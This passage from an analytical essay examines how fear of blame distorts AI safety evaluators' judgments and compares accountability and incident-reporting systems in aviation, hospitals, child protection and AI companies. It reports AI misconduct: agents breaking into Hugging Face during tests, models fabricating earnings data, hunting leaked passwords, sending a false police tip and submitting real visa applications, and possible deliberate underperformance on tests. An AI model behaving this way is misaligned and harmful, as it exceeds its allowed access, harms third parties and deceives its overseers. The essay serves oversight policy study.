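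Liu (2026), in *“急踩刹车”，OpenAI暂缓前沿模型训练两周*, a Chinese news report on the August pause, quotes online commenters who suspected that the pause was a marketing tactic or an excuse for a training run that had gone poorly. Investors were unhappy with OpenAI's revenue growth at the time. Liu gives no evidence for either suspicion, but an outsider would find it very hard to tell a safety pause from a failed training run.

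Anthropic and Google provide a rough comparison with OpenAI. Anthropic disclosed in July that its models had also broken into outside systems during safety tests, on three occasions according to Liu. It has faced less public anger than OpenAI, yet it too paused the general release of new advanced models in November, and Google withheld its most powerful model for a time. If blame were the main cause of caution, OpenAI, as the most heavily blamed company, should have stood out more for its caution. But Anthropic and Google also saw what happened to OpenAI, and fear of a similar scandal could have made their evaluators more cautious.

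Constantin reports that on October 29 OpenAI announced it had replayed the Hugging Face attack to its new monitors. They flagged it more than 30 hours ahead, which would have been enough time to stop it. However, the people who built the monitors already knew what the attack looked like, and almost any monitor will catch one known attack if it is sensitive enough. To judge the monitors, we would also need to know how often they interrupt harmless work.

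### Three dismissals at OpenAI

On October 1, 2026, *The Wall Street Journal* reported that OpenAI had fired three safety staff: Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Balesni and Korbak had worked on the company's investigation of the break-in, and Korbak was the technical contact for METR, according to *Controversy swirls at OpenAI over firing of safety team members* (Forlini, 2026). Wang was a program manager on the safety team.

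All three deny wrongdoing. Korbak says OpenAI told him, but not in writing, that the reason was how he had communicated with METR. "Talking to METR was my job," he wrote. Balesni says the company accused him of talking too much to outside safety organizations and implied that he had leaked its intellectual property, which he denies. In Wang's case, the reason was that she had opened an executive's email. She says that OpenAI had given her access for her work and that the IT department didn't remove it when she asked.

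OpenAI, however, told NPR that the three researchers had broken its rules on sensitive information more than once, and that the violations went beyond their work with an outside evaluation group (*Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety*, 2026). A research leader wrote in an internal memo, "We do not terminate employees for raising concerns." The leader also "strongly" agreed with the three researchers' recommendations, which included keeping outside assessors and preserving people's ability to monitor the models. OpenAI said publicly that the dismissals "were not about safety concerns or speaking out" (ABC News, *OpenAI fires 3 safety researchers in dispute over AI risks*, 2026).

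Constantin reports that, according to the letter from House Democrats, OpenAI checked the researchers' personal phones and found that they had turned on disappearing messages in their chats with Ryan Greenblatt, the Redwood contractor on METR's investigation. They might have done this to hide leaks or simply for privacy, and the messages that would settle the question may no longer exist. The lawmakers asked OpenAI to explain by November 13 what the three had shared and why it was a reason to dismiss them.

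Outsiders can't tell which side is right. Two of the three had worked on the same embarrassing investigation, which looks suspicious. But people who deal with outside investigators handle far more sensitive material than most employees and have more chances to break the rules about it, so the same pattern could appear without retaliation. OpenAI had also delayed GPT-6.1 Astra over its researchers' concerns three days before the news of the dismissals. The three feared that the company would use their case to end its work with METR, but in November it named METR as one of its embedded assessors. None of this rules out retaliation, because a company can welcome concerns that reach its own executives and still punish people who share them outside.

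### What colleagues may have learned from the dismissals

On October 8, the three fired researchers published a four-page letter saying that OpenAI's communications about the dismissals had made former colleagues "afraid to speak". According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Fired Safety Researchers Deny Misconduct* (2026), they addressed it to three of the company's oversight groups, including the Safety Advisory Group, which recommends whether to release a model.

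This is the most direct claim so far that events after an AI incident have frightened safety staff. It comes from three people in a dispute with the company, who were describing the feelings of others, and nobody has published a survey of the employees who stayed. The claim is plausible even if OpenAI has told the truth, because the company hasn't disclosed exactly what the three did, perhaps to protect their privacy or its own legal position. Employees who don't know exactly what is forbidden will probably avoid anything close to it, and may stop having conversations that the rules allow.

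Staff seemed much less afraid in the summer. After the break-in, more than a thousand employees of leading AI companies signed a public letter calling for slower development, according to NPR. But OpenAI's employees had some reasons for caution before 2026. In 2024 Vox revealed that people leaving the company stood to lose equity they had already earned unless they signed a lifelong promise not to criticize it.

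OpenAI has not accused any of the three of causing the break-in or failing to prevent it. The social workers dismissed after Peter Connelly's death, by contrast, lost their jobs over their handling of his case. An evaluator who learns from the OpenAI dismissals that careless talk is dangerous has no new reason to reject a borderline model or overstate the certainty of a test result. Of the three distortions, the only one the dismissals could plausibly cause is that evaluators hide uncertainty, mainly from outsiders.

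Suppose an evaluator suspects that a model deliberately did badly on a test, and the person who knows most about this works at Redwood. Before October the evaluator might have messaged that person for advice. Now the evaluator might ask nobody, decide the suspicion was probably nothing, and leave it out of the report. The report would seem honest to everyone involved, including the evaluator. OpenAI could fairly reply that its rules exist for good reasons and that staff can raise the same doubt with a colleague, provided a colleague knows as much as the person at Redwood. If staff respond by moving their conversations from private chats to official channels, OpenAI's records of their doubts may even improve.

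There is no evidence yet that any evaluator has behaved in either way. The nearest thing to a documented effect on safety work comes from METR and predates the dismissals. In a footnote, METR says it knew that its report might discourage companies from inviting outside investigators in future, and that this affected "judgment calls" during drafting, editing and redaction. It stands by its substantive conclusions. METR was worried about losing access, not about being blamed, but the effect could be similar, because in both cases an assessor chooses words partly for their consequences. METR also told its readers about the pressure, which a frightened assessor would be unlikely to do.

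### Robinson's case against trial and error

David Robinson announced his resignation from OpenAI in *The Atlantic* on October 3. He had overseen the safety reports for 12 major OpenAI launches and helped write its Preparedness Framework. He argued that AI companies were not "nearly careful enough" and needed safeguards more like those in aviation and nuclear power, according to Reuters' *OpenAI safety employee quits, says ‘time for trial and error is over’* (2026). OpenAI replied that it makes sure its models don't become more capable than it can safely manage, and pauses training or holds models back when necessary.

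Robinson mainly criticized iterative deployment, OpenAI's practice of releasing a system, watching for problems and then improving the safeguards. He wrote that this approach "guarantees periodic failures" and that the failures grow as the systems become more capable, according to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI Safety Employee Resigns, Saying the Company's 'Culture Is Broken'* (2026).

If he is right, it makes little sense to blame evaluators for each failure. As with the 300 families, a long enough run of launches will probably produce an incident even if the evaluators judge every launch correctly. If executives knew and accepted this, they would bear most of the responsibility, rather than whoever happened to test the model that failed.

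A reasonable defense of the policy is that some problems appear only when real people use a system, and it is better to discover them while they are small. Aviation itself became safer partly by investigating crashes. Robinson replies that this stops working once a single failure can be very large, and the break-in supports that. But OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face during an internal test, and most of them were copies of a research model that the company did not intend to release. Slower releases alone would therefore not have prevented the attack, though more careful testing might have.

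Robinson left in protest at the company's culture and did not say that anyone had blamed him. TechCrunch, which covered his resignation, reported no connection with the three dismissals. His essay is good evidence that an experienced insider thought OpenAI was too careless, but almost no evidence about whether staff feared blame.

### Departures from other companies

The publicized departures at other companies have mostly been resignations. In February 2026 Mrinank Sharma, who led safeguards research at Anthropic, left with a public letter warning that "the world is in peril", and senior people quit xAI, according to Entrepreneur's *AI Researchers Are Quitting OpenAI and Anthropic*. Those departures came months before the break-in. NPR reported that another Anthropic researcher resigned in September and issued dire warnings about AI, partly because of what had happened at Hugging Face. Resigning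 and then speaking to the press doesn't clearly indicate a fear of blame.

Resignations can change a safety team's advice even when no evaluator changes their estimate. Suppose three of ten evaluators think a model has a 30 percent chance of being dangerous, and the other seven put it at 5 percent. The average is 12.5 percent, so a team with a threshold of 10 percent would recommend against release. If the three most worried evaluators resign, the average falls to 5 percent and the team recommends release. Someone who compared the team's advice before and after a scandal might wrongly conclude that fear or commercial pressure had changed the evaluators' minds.

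## Judging decisions by how they were made

A company that wants its most worried evaluators to stay and to write down their concerns could promise to judge them by how they reached their advice. Psychologists call this process accountability. If a model they approved later does harm, the evaluators have to show that they chose sensible tests and reported both the results and their doubts. Under outcome accountability, they have to answer for the harm itself, however carefully they worked.

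In theory, the promise removes the motive for all three distortions. Evaluators who are judged on their reasoning gain nothing by blocking a model that is probably fine, or by deleting a doubt they had written down. But this works only if reviewers can tell good reasoning from bad. The case for it would also be stronger if people reasoned better when they had to answer for their reasoning.

### What happened when researchers compared the two

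Karen Siegel-Jacobs and Frank Yates ran an early test in *Effects of procedural and outcome accountability on judgment quality* (1996). They asked people for probability judgments, telling some that they would have to explain how they reached their answers and others that they would be judged only on accuracy. Those who expected to explain their reasoning judged better, partly because they used more of the available information. Accountability for outcomes did not help and, if anything, made judgments worse.

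Itamar Simonson and Barry Staw had found something similar in *Deescalation Strategies* (1992). They told students about a product that was failing after an earlier investment and asked how much more to spend on it. Students chose to spend less when they expected to be judged on how they made the decision than when they expected to be judged on the result. Lerner and Tetlock suggested in their 1999 review that answering for a result makes people want to justify themselves, while answering for a method makes them weigh the alternatives more evenly.

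The advantage of process accountability depends on the kind of problem. In *The effects of process and outcome accountability on judgment process and performance*, Bart de Langhe and two colleagues (2011) had people predict a quantity from several clues. Process accountability helped when each clue added something to the answer, but it gave no advantage when the meaning of one clue depended on another. Evaluators face many problems of the second kind, such as interpreting a low score on a hacking test, which is reassuring if the model was trying but worrying if it was not.

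The largest experiment found the opposite. In *Accountability and adaptive performance under uncertainty* (2017), Welton Chang and colleagues, including Patil, Mellers and Tetlock, randomly assigned more than a thousand forecasters to four groups for a ten-month tournament. One group answered to nobody. The others answered for their reasoning (the process group), their accuracy (the outcome group), or both. All three accountable groups were more accurate than the first, but the outcome group did better than the process group, and the gap grew over time. The process group shared knowledge more effectively, which made the people who read what they shared more accurate. Forecasters who answered for both were more accurate than the process group and shared knowledge better than the outcome group.

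These results conflict less than they seem to. Forecasters in a long tournament repeatedly find out where they went wrong, so they can work out which ways of thinking succeed. People in a single laboratory session worry about a bad result but have very little chance to learn from it. Nobody in any of these studies risked losing a career, so the findings are only a rough guide to what would happen at an AI company. But they do suggest that outcome accountability works best where results come in quickly and often, which is mostly not the case for release decisions.

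### Why accuracy scores cannot police a small risk

Suppose a release has a 5 percent chance of causing a serious incident, and an evaluator who wants to please the chief executive reports 1 percent. The company grades its evaluators by the Brier score, a squared penalty that Tetlock and Mellers described for intelligence analysts. For a reported probability q, the expected score is 0.05 × (1 − q)² + 0.95 × q². A stricter rule, log loss, is the negative natural logarithm of the probability the evaluator gave to the actual outcome. Lower scores are better under both rules.

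| Reported risk (true risk 5%) | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 0.0475 | 0.199 |
| 1% | 0.0491 | 0.240 |

On average, the honest answer scores better under both rules, but only slightly better under the Brier score. If the company makes a dozen releases a year, there is a 54 percent chance that none of them causes an incident, and in such a year the evaluator who said 1 percent gets the better score. It would take about 460 releases, or 38 years, for the expected gap in Brier scores to stand out clearly from luck. Log loss penalizes the understatement more heavily, but it would still take roughly 290 releases, or 24 years.

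A run of incidents would discredit the evaluator's 1 percent estimate sooner, because two or more incidents in a dozen releases would have less than a 1 percent chance of happening if the estimate were right. But even if the true risk were 5 percent, a dozen releases would produce that many incidents only about one time in eight.

Scores are much more useful for common events, such as outside testers breaking a safeguard. If the true monthly chance of that is 30 percent and an evaluator keeps reporting 10, the difference should show after about 80 forecasts, which a team covering ten safeguards could make in eight months. A company could reasonably hold evaluators accountable for outcomes on such events. But someone who reports honestly on routine break-ins may still distort an estimate that could stop a launch. For rare and severe risks, the company has little except the evaluator's reasoning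 to judge.

### Honest errors, risky habits and recklessness

Reviewers who examine the reasoning behind a decision will sometimes find it was bad. Safety specialists in aviation and health care use the term "just culture" for a workplace rule that spares honest mistakes but punishes recklessness. Munro wants child protection agencies to adopt a just culture and distinguishes it from a "blame free culture", since willful or malicious behavior deserves blame.

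David Marx, an engineer and lawyer whose 2001 primer brought the idea to American hospitals, put a third category between honest error and recklessness, for risks that people have stopped noticing. An evaluator who misreads one line of a long transcript at midnight has made an honest error. Managers should help that person and fix whatever made the line easy to misread. An evaluator who no longer opens the transcripts at all, because the automatic summary is nearly always right, has a risky habit that managers should coach them out of. An evaluator who signs a form stating that a safeguard works, knowing that nobody has tested it, is being reckless and deserves punishment even if the safeguard holds, although an employer that judges only by outcomes would not punish them.

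Most of the difficult cases involve habits that a whole team usually shares. Munro gives the example of social workers who take shortcuts in the manual's procedures to save time. When a shortcut leaves a child unprotected, the agency punishes the worker on that case, but the others keep taking it because they still don't have enough time.

To tell an honest error from something worse, reviewers can use the psychologist James Reason's substitution test, in which they consider whether another competent person with similar training would have done the same in the same situation. In Munro's version, reviewers compare a worker with a group of professionals of similar rank, specialism or experience, who do not all have to agree. An AI company could give three evaluators from another team the file as it stood on the day of the decision and ask what they would have advised. The evaluators should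 not be told how things turned out, because hindsight bias would distort their answers.

This test excuses anything the whole profession does badly. English courts faced the same problem. Since 1957 they have generally cleared doctors who followed a practice that a responsible body of doctors accepted, but in 1997 the House of Lords added that judges may reject such a practice if it does not stand up to logical analysis. AI evaluation needs that exception more than medicine does, because the field is a few years old, few people have done the job, and what most of them do may not be very good.

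A just culture also depends on people knowing in advance which conduct will be punished. After OpenAI dismissed them, Korbak, Wang and Balesni complained in their letter *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that conduct the company had treated as normal one month had become grounds for sudden dismissal the next. OpenAI said the three had committed a "breach of trust", according to CBS News' *OpenAI defends firing AI safety researchers over alleged "breach of trust"* (2026).

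### Munro's nine principles

Munro adapted her standards from the police, where officers had also found it safer to follow a rule than to use their judgment. In 2011 the Association of Chief Police Officers issued risk principles drawn up by consensus after consultation with psychologists, criminologists, philosophers and police officers. Munro discussed them with several groups of social workers and published nine adapted principles in 2018.

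The first three principles concern the decision itself. The child's safety and well-being come first, so workers should never choose the second-best option because it is easier to defend. Workers have to decide without knowing everything, and waiting for more information can leave a child in danger. They must weigh the likely benefits and harms of every option, including doing nothing.

The next three principles are for whoever reviews the decision later. Reviewers should judge the quality of the decision without regard to its outcome. They should consider the conditions at the time, such as workload, deadlines, supervision and earlier decisions in the case. They should also hold the worker to the standard of comparable peers at that time. Under the last three, the agency should study its successes as well as its failures, share information properly with its partners, and support staff who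 have followed the principles.

The seventh principle, on learning from successes, is probably the most useful for an AI company. Munro wants agencies to regularly and openly examine a selection of decisions, including ones that turned out well. As with the 300 families, reviewers who read only the failures can't tell whether a warning sign was unusual.

There is no good evidence that the principles change behavior. Munro offered them as a basis for discussion, and nobody seems to have published a comparison of agencies that use them with agencies that don't. She concedes that careful reviewers may still disagree. The ninth principle is the weakest, because an employer can only promise its own support. Even if Haringey had adopted all nine in 2007, Ed Balls would still have removed Sharon Shoesmith on live television. An AI company also can't control how a state attorney general or a newspaper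 responds, and can only make sure that a good record exists when they investigate.

### A release decision on paper

Suppose a company decides in January not to release any model with more than a 2 percent chance of giving decisive help, within a year, to a cyberattack that does $100 million of damage. When a model is ready in May, five evaluators separately write down their estimates of that chance, before they meet and before anyone asks the chief executive for a view. The record might look like this.

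| Entry | Example |
|---|---|
| Evidence | Completed 9 of 50 hacking tasks; outside testers broke one safeguard, since repaired |
| Estimates | 0.5, 1, 1.5, 3 and 6 percent |
| Doubts | The model may have underperformed on purpose; nobody has retested the repaired safeguard |
| Dissent | The evaluator at 6 percent explains why, in that person's own words |
| Threshold | 2 percent, set in January |
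| Decision | The chief executive's, with reasons and a signature |

The model would pass if the report gave only the middle estimate, 1.5 percent, but fail on the average of the five, 2.4 percent. So the company has to choose between the two in January, when nobody knows which one will suit it. It should also decide then what to do when the estimates fall on both sides of the threshold, as they do here. One sensible rule is to delay for a fixed time and run whichever test could best resolve the disagreement, which in this example would be a test of whether the model was holding back.

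The evaluators estimate the risk, and the chief executive decides whether to accept it. If one person does both, caution or ambition can bias the estimate, as caution did in the estimate of Iraq's weapons. If different people do them, an evaluator can write 2.4 percent without having to decide whether that is too high. If the chief executive releases the model anyway and it does harm, an investigator can see who knew what. The dissenter is safe from blame, and the four who gave lower estimates have to explain only how they reached them.

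The evaluators have to finish the record before the launch, because afterward they would mostly write down reasons the launch was right. A plaintiff's lawyer could still use the doubts they recorded, and no form can prevent that by itself.

### What AI companies already require

Engineers in aviation and nuclear power write something more ambitious, called a safety case. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026) defines it as a structured, defensible argument that a system is acceptably safe to deploy in a particular setting. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) recommends that governments encourage AI companies to write and share safety cases.

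The method doesn't transfer easily to advanced AI. Long (2026), a doctoral student in safety assurance, explains in *Safety Cases Have an Agent Foundations Problem* that engineers first draw a boundary around the parts of the world they control, then argue that the system is safe under stated conditions, usually when people use it as intended. Long thinks anyone who tries this with advanced AI will soon run into unsolved scientific problems. The agents that attacked Hugging Face did so by leaving the boundary, and the main worry about a model that is good at hacking is that some people won't use it as intended.

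On September 28, 2026, OpenAI said in *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* that it now believes structured safety documentation should be a condition of continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning (training by reward). It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" and acknowledged that it can't yet make them as rigorous as those for aircraft or reactors. The guidelines don't cover release.

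They still contain much of the procedure above. *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, a Chinese news report by 卜, says the documentation must cover how the company trains the model to behave, contains it and monitors it. A different team member then looks for flaws in the argument and independently assesses the risk in a dissent report, and the training team must reply. Senior leaders, including the head of safety and the chief scientist, review the result, and each can veto the run. The company must also have a plan ready to pause every affected run at once if someone finds a new problem that could undermine the argument, such as a security flaw.

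The dissent report is the best idea here. It is hard to blame someone for raising objections when the company told them to, so the assignment protects people who already had doubts. But people without doubts have to write one too, and readers may learn to treat the reports as a ritual. The independent risk assessment should help with this by showing reviewers how much weight the dissenter gives the objections, since the same five objections could come with a risk estimate of half a percent or 10 percent.

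The vetoes have more of a downside. Suppose three leaders each have a 60 percent chance of vetoing a dangerous run and a 10 percent chance of vetoing a safe one. If they judge independently, they will stop 94 percent of dangerous runs and 27 percent of safe ones. Suppose a scandal then frightens them, and those chances rise to 70 and 20 percent. They will stop 97 percent of dangerous runs, a small gain, but also 49 percent of safe ones. Real reviewers talk to each other, so the true figures would be less extreme. Still, giving several people a veto amplifies the effect of fear, because any one of them can stop a run.

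OpenAI also includes safety in performance reviews. According to 卜, the senior leader in charge of a run is directly accountable for the safety case and for the response to any incident. Reviewers could judge the leader's process by assessing whether the safety case was sound and the response quick. They could instead judge the outcome by lowering the leader's rating after any incident, which would give the leader a reason to want nothing classified as an incident.

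OpenAI relies on its *Preparedness Framework* for releases, and in May OpenAI (2026) described it as still the foundation of its approach. The framework already has preset thresholds and an advisory group separate from the person who decides. Both features are common. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* finds accountability arrangements in all 12 company policies it compares and capability thresholds in most. *All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) describes Anthropic's plan for an "affirmative case" that identifies the most pressing risks from a model with bad aims and explains how the company has reduced them. Google DeepMind's internal councils review and approve the response when a model reaches an alert threshold.

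Almost none of the companies seem to give a number for how likely harm has to be before they would decide not to go ahead. Their thresholds only describe what a model can do. Anthropic comes closest in its Risk Reports, but "very unlikely" could mean 1 percent or 10. MIRI's *Existing Safety Frameworks Imply Unreasonable Confidence* argues that any list of warning signs will be incomplete, and that a company should estimate the total risk of what it is doing and stop if that exceeds the expected benefit. Such an estimate would be partly guesswork, but a company that releases a model has already acted as if the risk were low enough, so it may as well write down how low it thinks the risk is.

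### The box-ticking objection

Child protection in England already had a great deal of process, and Munro spent her 2011 review arguing against it. Targets had drawn attention away from whether anyone was helping the child. In her phrase, the system focused on "doing things right" when it should have focused on doing the right thing. A skeptic could fairly ask why AI companies should copy process from a profession that had too much of it.

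Munro's two positions are consistent, because following a procedure is different from reasoning well. But the two are hard to keep apart in practice, since a reviewer can check in seconds whether a deadline was met, while judging someone's reasoning takes hours and can lead to an argument. Unless someone works to prevent it, process accountability will probably be reduced to checking forms. Patil, Tetlock and Mellers warn of this in *Accountability Systems and Group Norms* (2017), which contrasts the mindless conformity that process accountability can encourage with the reckless deviation that judging people by results can produce.

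Fear of blame speeds up this decay. Munro observes that people who want to avoid blame may trust statistical risk scores too much, because they can then leave the hard decision to the tool. An evaluator could rely on a benchmark's pass mark for the same reason.

Westover (2026) makes a harsher version of the objection in *Safety-case-based pacing is not the right way to pace right now*, arguing that nobody knows, even in theory, how to make a compelling case that a model capable enough to be dangerous is safe. Westover therefore expects reviewers to fall back on unprincipled judgments under heavy pressure to continue, so that companies carry on as dangerously as before with "a stamp of approval". Westover also argues that companies will have less reason to run tests in which a model might misbehave, since a bad result could halt their work.

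That last point is serious, because doubt is hardest to detect when it is hidden by not running a test. The wider argument is right that no procedure can supply missing science. If evaluators can't honestly put the risk below 10 percent, good paperwork won't make the model safer. But it would require somebody to sign off on releasing a model with a 10 percent risk, which is harder than signing off on one that "did not cross the threshold". Westover prefers blunter rules, such as barring companies from using any model for AI research until it is six months old. This rule would delay safe models as long as dangerous ones. It also has an advantage Westover doesn't claim, which is that an evaluator's fear couldn't distort the decision because no evaluator would make it.

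Munro recommended fewer rules and better inspections. She wanted the government to abolish fixed timescales for assessments while keeping the principle that help should be timely, and she wanted inspectors to arrive unannounced and find out whether children were better off. An outside assessor could do something similar at an AI company by picking an old release record at random and asking the people who wrote it to explain their estimates, which would be hard for evaluators who had only filled in the form.

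A company could also test the reviewers by occasionally sending them a safety case with a serious flaw planted in it, such as a containment argument that relies on a safeguard somebody has switched off. It would then see whether they notice the flaw before anyone acts on the case. If they approve three flawed cases in a row, they are probably not checking carefully, since reviewers who catch even half of such flaws would miss all three only one time in eight.

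## Separating investigation from punishment

Reviewers inside an AI company work for the same employer as the evaluators they review, and that employer can dismiss any of them. Evaluators may therefore doubt that a frank answer is safe, even if the company has promised to judge them by their reasoning. American pilots had the same doubt in the 1970s, and the government responded by having one agency learn from errors and another punish them.

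### How aviation divides the work

In December 1974 a TWA airliner flew into a mountain while approaching Washington's Dulles airport, and all 92 people on board died. The crew had misunderstood when they could safely descend. Six weeks earlier a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake on the same approach and narrowly avoided crashing. United warned its own pilots, but TWA's pilots never received the warning.

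The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, then set up a system for reporting near misses. Pilots had reason not to report their own mistakes to the agency that could suspend their licenses, so NASA, which has no power over them, took over running the system. A pilot who strays from an assigned altitude, for example, can send NASA an account within ten days. NASA's analysts study it, remove the pilot's name and send back a slip proving that the pilot filed a report.

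The FAA promises not to use these accounts to punish anyone. If it learns of the error some other way, it can still record a violation, but it won't fine or suspend a pilot who has the slip. This protection applies only if the error was inadvertent, the pilot had no violation in the previous five years, and the incident doesn't show that the pilot is unfit to fly. The promise doesn't cover crimes or accidents, and NASA passes those reports on with the names attached.

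An evaluator with the same protection could admit that a model nearly escaped because of a badly configured test. Evaluators would then hide less of their uncertainty. The protection would do little to reduce excessive caution or overconfident judgments, because those come mostly from fear of a disaster, and the protection ends if a disaster happens.

In *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, Wei and Heim (2026) reviewed incident reporting in nine American industries, including nuclear power, dams, pesticides and aviation. They found that few systems try to serve both learning and accountability, because the two goals usually need opposite designs. NASA's aviation system, often called the gold standard for voluntary reporting, has received more than two million reports since 1975 and has revealed hazards that no other source had picked up.

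None of this proves that the system prevented crashes, since aircraft, training and air traffic control all improved over the same decades. Some pilots also report mainly to get the slip, so the number of reports is a poor guide to how common an error is. And somebody still has to act on the information. In January 2025 an army helicopter and an airliner collided near Reagan National Airport in Washington, killing 67 people. Investigators found that the FAA already had data showing that helicopters and airliners had come too close together near the airport more than 15,000 times in just over three years.

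The railroads copied the system, and NASA runs their version too. Only 23 of about 800 American railroad companies joined, and some later left because they thought it was ineffective. Wei and Heim doubt that AI companies would be more willing to join. These companies compete fiercely and are reluctant to share technical details. Their staff also have almost no unions, which help run another of the FAA's voluntary programs.

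After a plane crash, a separate agency, the National Transportation Safety Board, investigates. It can't fine anyone or suspend a license. The airline and the manufacturer lend it their engineers, but it keeps their lawyers and insurers out of the investigation. The board then publishes its view of the probable cause, and federal law bars anyone from using its report as evidence in a lawsuit for damages. Families can still sue, using the investigators' factual findings, such as instrument readings and maintenance records, and hiring experts to interpret them.

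The law therefore keeps the board's conclusion from the jury but still lets the jury see the facts. A similar board for AI incidents could explain how a safety team had turned weak evidence into a firm yes, and every other company could learn from the explanation. This makes it a good remedy for overconfidence. It would do less to stop evaluators from hiding their uncertainty, because a plaintiff could still obtain their original notes. Newspapers can also publish the board's conclusion, so an evaluator who fears public blame would still have a reason to be too cautious.

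### Protected testimony in English hospitals

England borrowed part of this model for its health service. An investigation branch began work in 2017, and since October 2023 its successor, the Health Services Safety Investigations Body, has had a legal duty to keep what witnesses tell it confidential. It can compel people to answer questions, but it can't normally pass their answers to their employer, their professional regulator or the police. It can disclose them to deal with a serious and continuing danger to patients, and the High Court can order disclosure if the interests of justice outweigh the damage to future investigations.

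This protection covers the cases that NASA's excludes. A nurse who gave a fatal dose can describe what happened without supplying the evidence for a dismissal, though the hospital can still dismiss the nurse on other evidence. With the same protection, an evaluator could tell investigators after a disaster, "I thought that test was invalid, and I signed anyway." That would help the next safety team, but the chief executive needed to know before approving the release, and protecting what people tell investigators does much less to encourage evaluators to speak up at that stage.

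There seems to be no published study showing that witnesses have become franker or that the same harms recur less often. The body examines a small number of national problems, not every avoidable death. Hospitals and officials must reply to its recommendations but don't have to follow them. In 2025 a government-commissioned review led by Penny Dash said that too many bodies were issuing too many recommendations, and proposed moving the investigators into the Care Quality Commission, which inspects hospitals and can prosecute them. The legal protection could survive such a move, but staff might trust it less, given that pilots trusted NASA partly because it was not the regulator.

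### Child safeguarding reviews since 2018

Child protection in England has changed less. Since 2018, councils have had to notify a national panel within five working days when a child dies or suffers serious harm and abuse or neglect is suspected. The council, the police and the local health service then have 15 working days for a rapid review, which may lead to a longer one. Government guidance says that these reviews are for learning, and that holding people to account is a matter for other processes.

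The older serious case reviews carried much the same disclaimer, and it did not help the staff in Haringey. Social workers who talk to a reviewer today still have far less protection than hospital witnesses. The review usually becomes public, and the press can work out whose case it was. The arrangement therefore leaves all three distortions roughly unchanged, except that a reviewer who takes the guidance seriously may be fairer about what staff could have known.

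The main gain is that one panel now reads reviews from the whole country and can notice problems that a single council would miss. It is hard to tell whether children are safer. Notifications rose by about a fifth in 2020–21 and fell back the next year, which could reflect changes in how many children were hurt, how many cases the authorities saw during the pandemic, or how willing councils were to report them. Reviewers also still blame a lack of "professional curiosity", so the new system has not ended the habit of stopping at human error.

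### What AI companies have to report

AI companies face a mixture of legal duties, official advice and promises of their own.

| Arrangement | Who gets the report | What it covers | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's framework | The public | Misalignment that the company decides to disclose | Six or 12 business days, longer for complex cases |
| California's SB 53 | State emergency office | Mainly deaths, injuries and catastrophic harm | 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
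| EU AI Act and its code of practice | The EU's AI Office | Serious incidents, including major security breaches | Two to 15 days for a first report, depending on the harm |
| US practices of October 2026 | Three federal agencies | Incidents and near misses in training and testing | Voluntary |

OpenAI published *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* on September 16, 2026, together with reports on six incidents. Under the framework, any employee can flag a case. Safety and alignment staff then put it on one of three tracks, according to *OpenAI discloses six new safety incidents* (Fried and Sabin, 2026). The company publishes cases that are ready for disclosure within six business days and those that need a minor investigation within 12. Complex cases, which usually involve third parties, take longer, and legal or security obligations can delay any case.

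One of the six reports describes a model that searched public code for leaked passwords to online services, tried to use disposable email accounts, and made up earnings data when it couldn't find the real figures. OpenAI says it leans toward disclosure even when the significance of an incident is unclear. This should give evaluators less reason to hide uncertainty or overstate their findings, since they can report something odd without first proving that it matters. But staff who think the company is wrong to withhold a case can appeal only to senior leadership, and Fried and Sabin mention no promise to protect someone whose own mistake contributed to the incident. The dismissals two weeks later can't have made staff more confident that they would be protected.

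A short deadline also does little if nobody notices the incident. The earliest of OpenAI's six incidents dated from the previous October. *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance* (Hoefer, 2026) describes a case in which an Anthropic model sent a false tip to the Philadelphia police in July. Anthropic detected it in late September and told the police in early October. That was fairly quick after detection, but the police counted from July and complained of a delay of about two months.

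California's SB 53 carries fines of up to $1 million per violation, but its threshold for reporting incidents is high. Loss of control over a model must be reported only if it causes death or injury. A model deceiving its developer to get around monitoring must be reported even if no one is hurt, but only if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe and did not occur in a test designed to provoke it. California officials said the Hugging Face break-in did not meet the threshold, according to GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes*. The state later sued OpenAI over the break-in, even though SB 53 had not required the company to report it.

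Mandatory reporting can work. One study that Wei and Heim cite found that when American states made companies report data breaches to the attorney general, identity theft complaints fell by 10.1 percent on average. But companies also look for ways around the rules. Some states exempted breaches of encrypted data, and companies there did not report breaches even when the thieves had taken the encryption key. In states that closed this loophole, consumer complaints about data breaches fell by 13.1 percent. An AI company with a similar incentive could describe an incident as part of a test. SB 53 may therefore encourage some staff to word their descriptions to avoid reporting, and it does not address excessive caution.

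The EU's rules are broader. The AI Act requires companies with the most capable models to track serious incidents and report them without undue delay. A voluntary code of practice sets the deadlines: two days for serious disruption to critical infrastructure, five for a serious cybersecurity breach, ten for a death and 15 for other serious harm. OpenAI notified the EU about the Hugging Face incident. But GovAI points out that the EU requires neither an independent investigation nor routine sharing of the lessons with other developers. A company can therefore report a failure on time without anyone outside the company investigating it. The regulator learns about the harm, but perhaps very little about whether somebody had been overconfident or had kept quiet about a doubt.

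The American practices of October 2026, published jointly by the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the National Security Agency and the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, come closest to NASA's system. The practices define a "control incident" as one in which an AI agent takes significant actions that nobody told it to take and so compromises the controls on it, whether or not anyone outside the company is harmed. An attack that someone tricked the model into carrying out doesn't count. A control near miss is an event that created a foreseeable or imminent risk of such an incident.

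Under these definitions, the Hugging Face break-in would almost certainly have counted, and so would the agents' earlier message board. Hoefer thinks the same of another Anthropic case, in which a model was supposed to practice on a copy of a government form. When the copy failed to load, the model found the real website and submitted 20 incomplete visa applications between May and August. Companies following the practices would keep logs that nobody can secretly alter, look for root causes and strengthen controls before restarting the system. Such a record could reveal both overconfident judgments and doubts that were left out.

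But the practices are voluntary, and Hoefer points out that a candid report could help a plaintiff or prosecutor. The White House's Super Intelligence Force has told companies that they must disclose incidents immediately, and an official at the Department of War is designing a disclosure process. An AI engineer will find it much harder to tell which part of the government will eventually read a report than pilots did, who could see that NASA and the FAA were separate.

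### Assessors inside the companies

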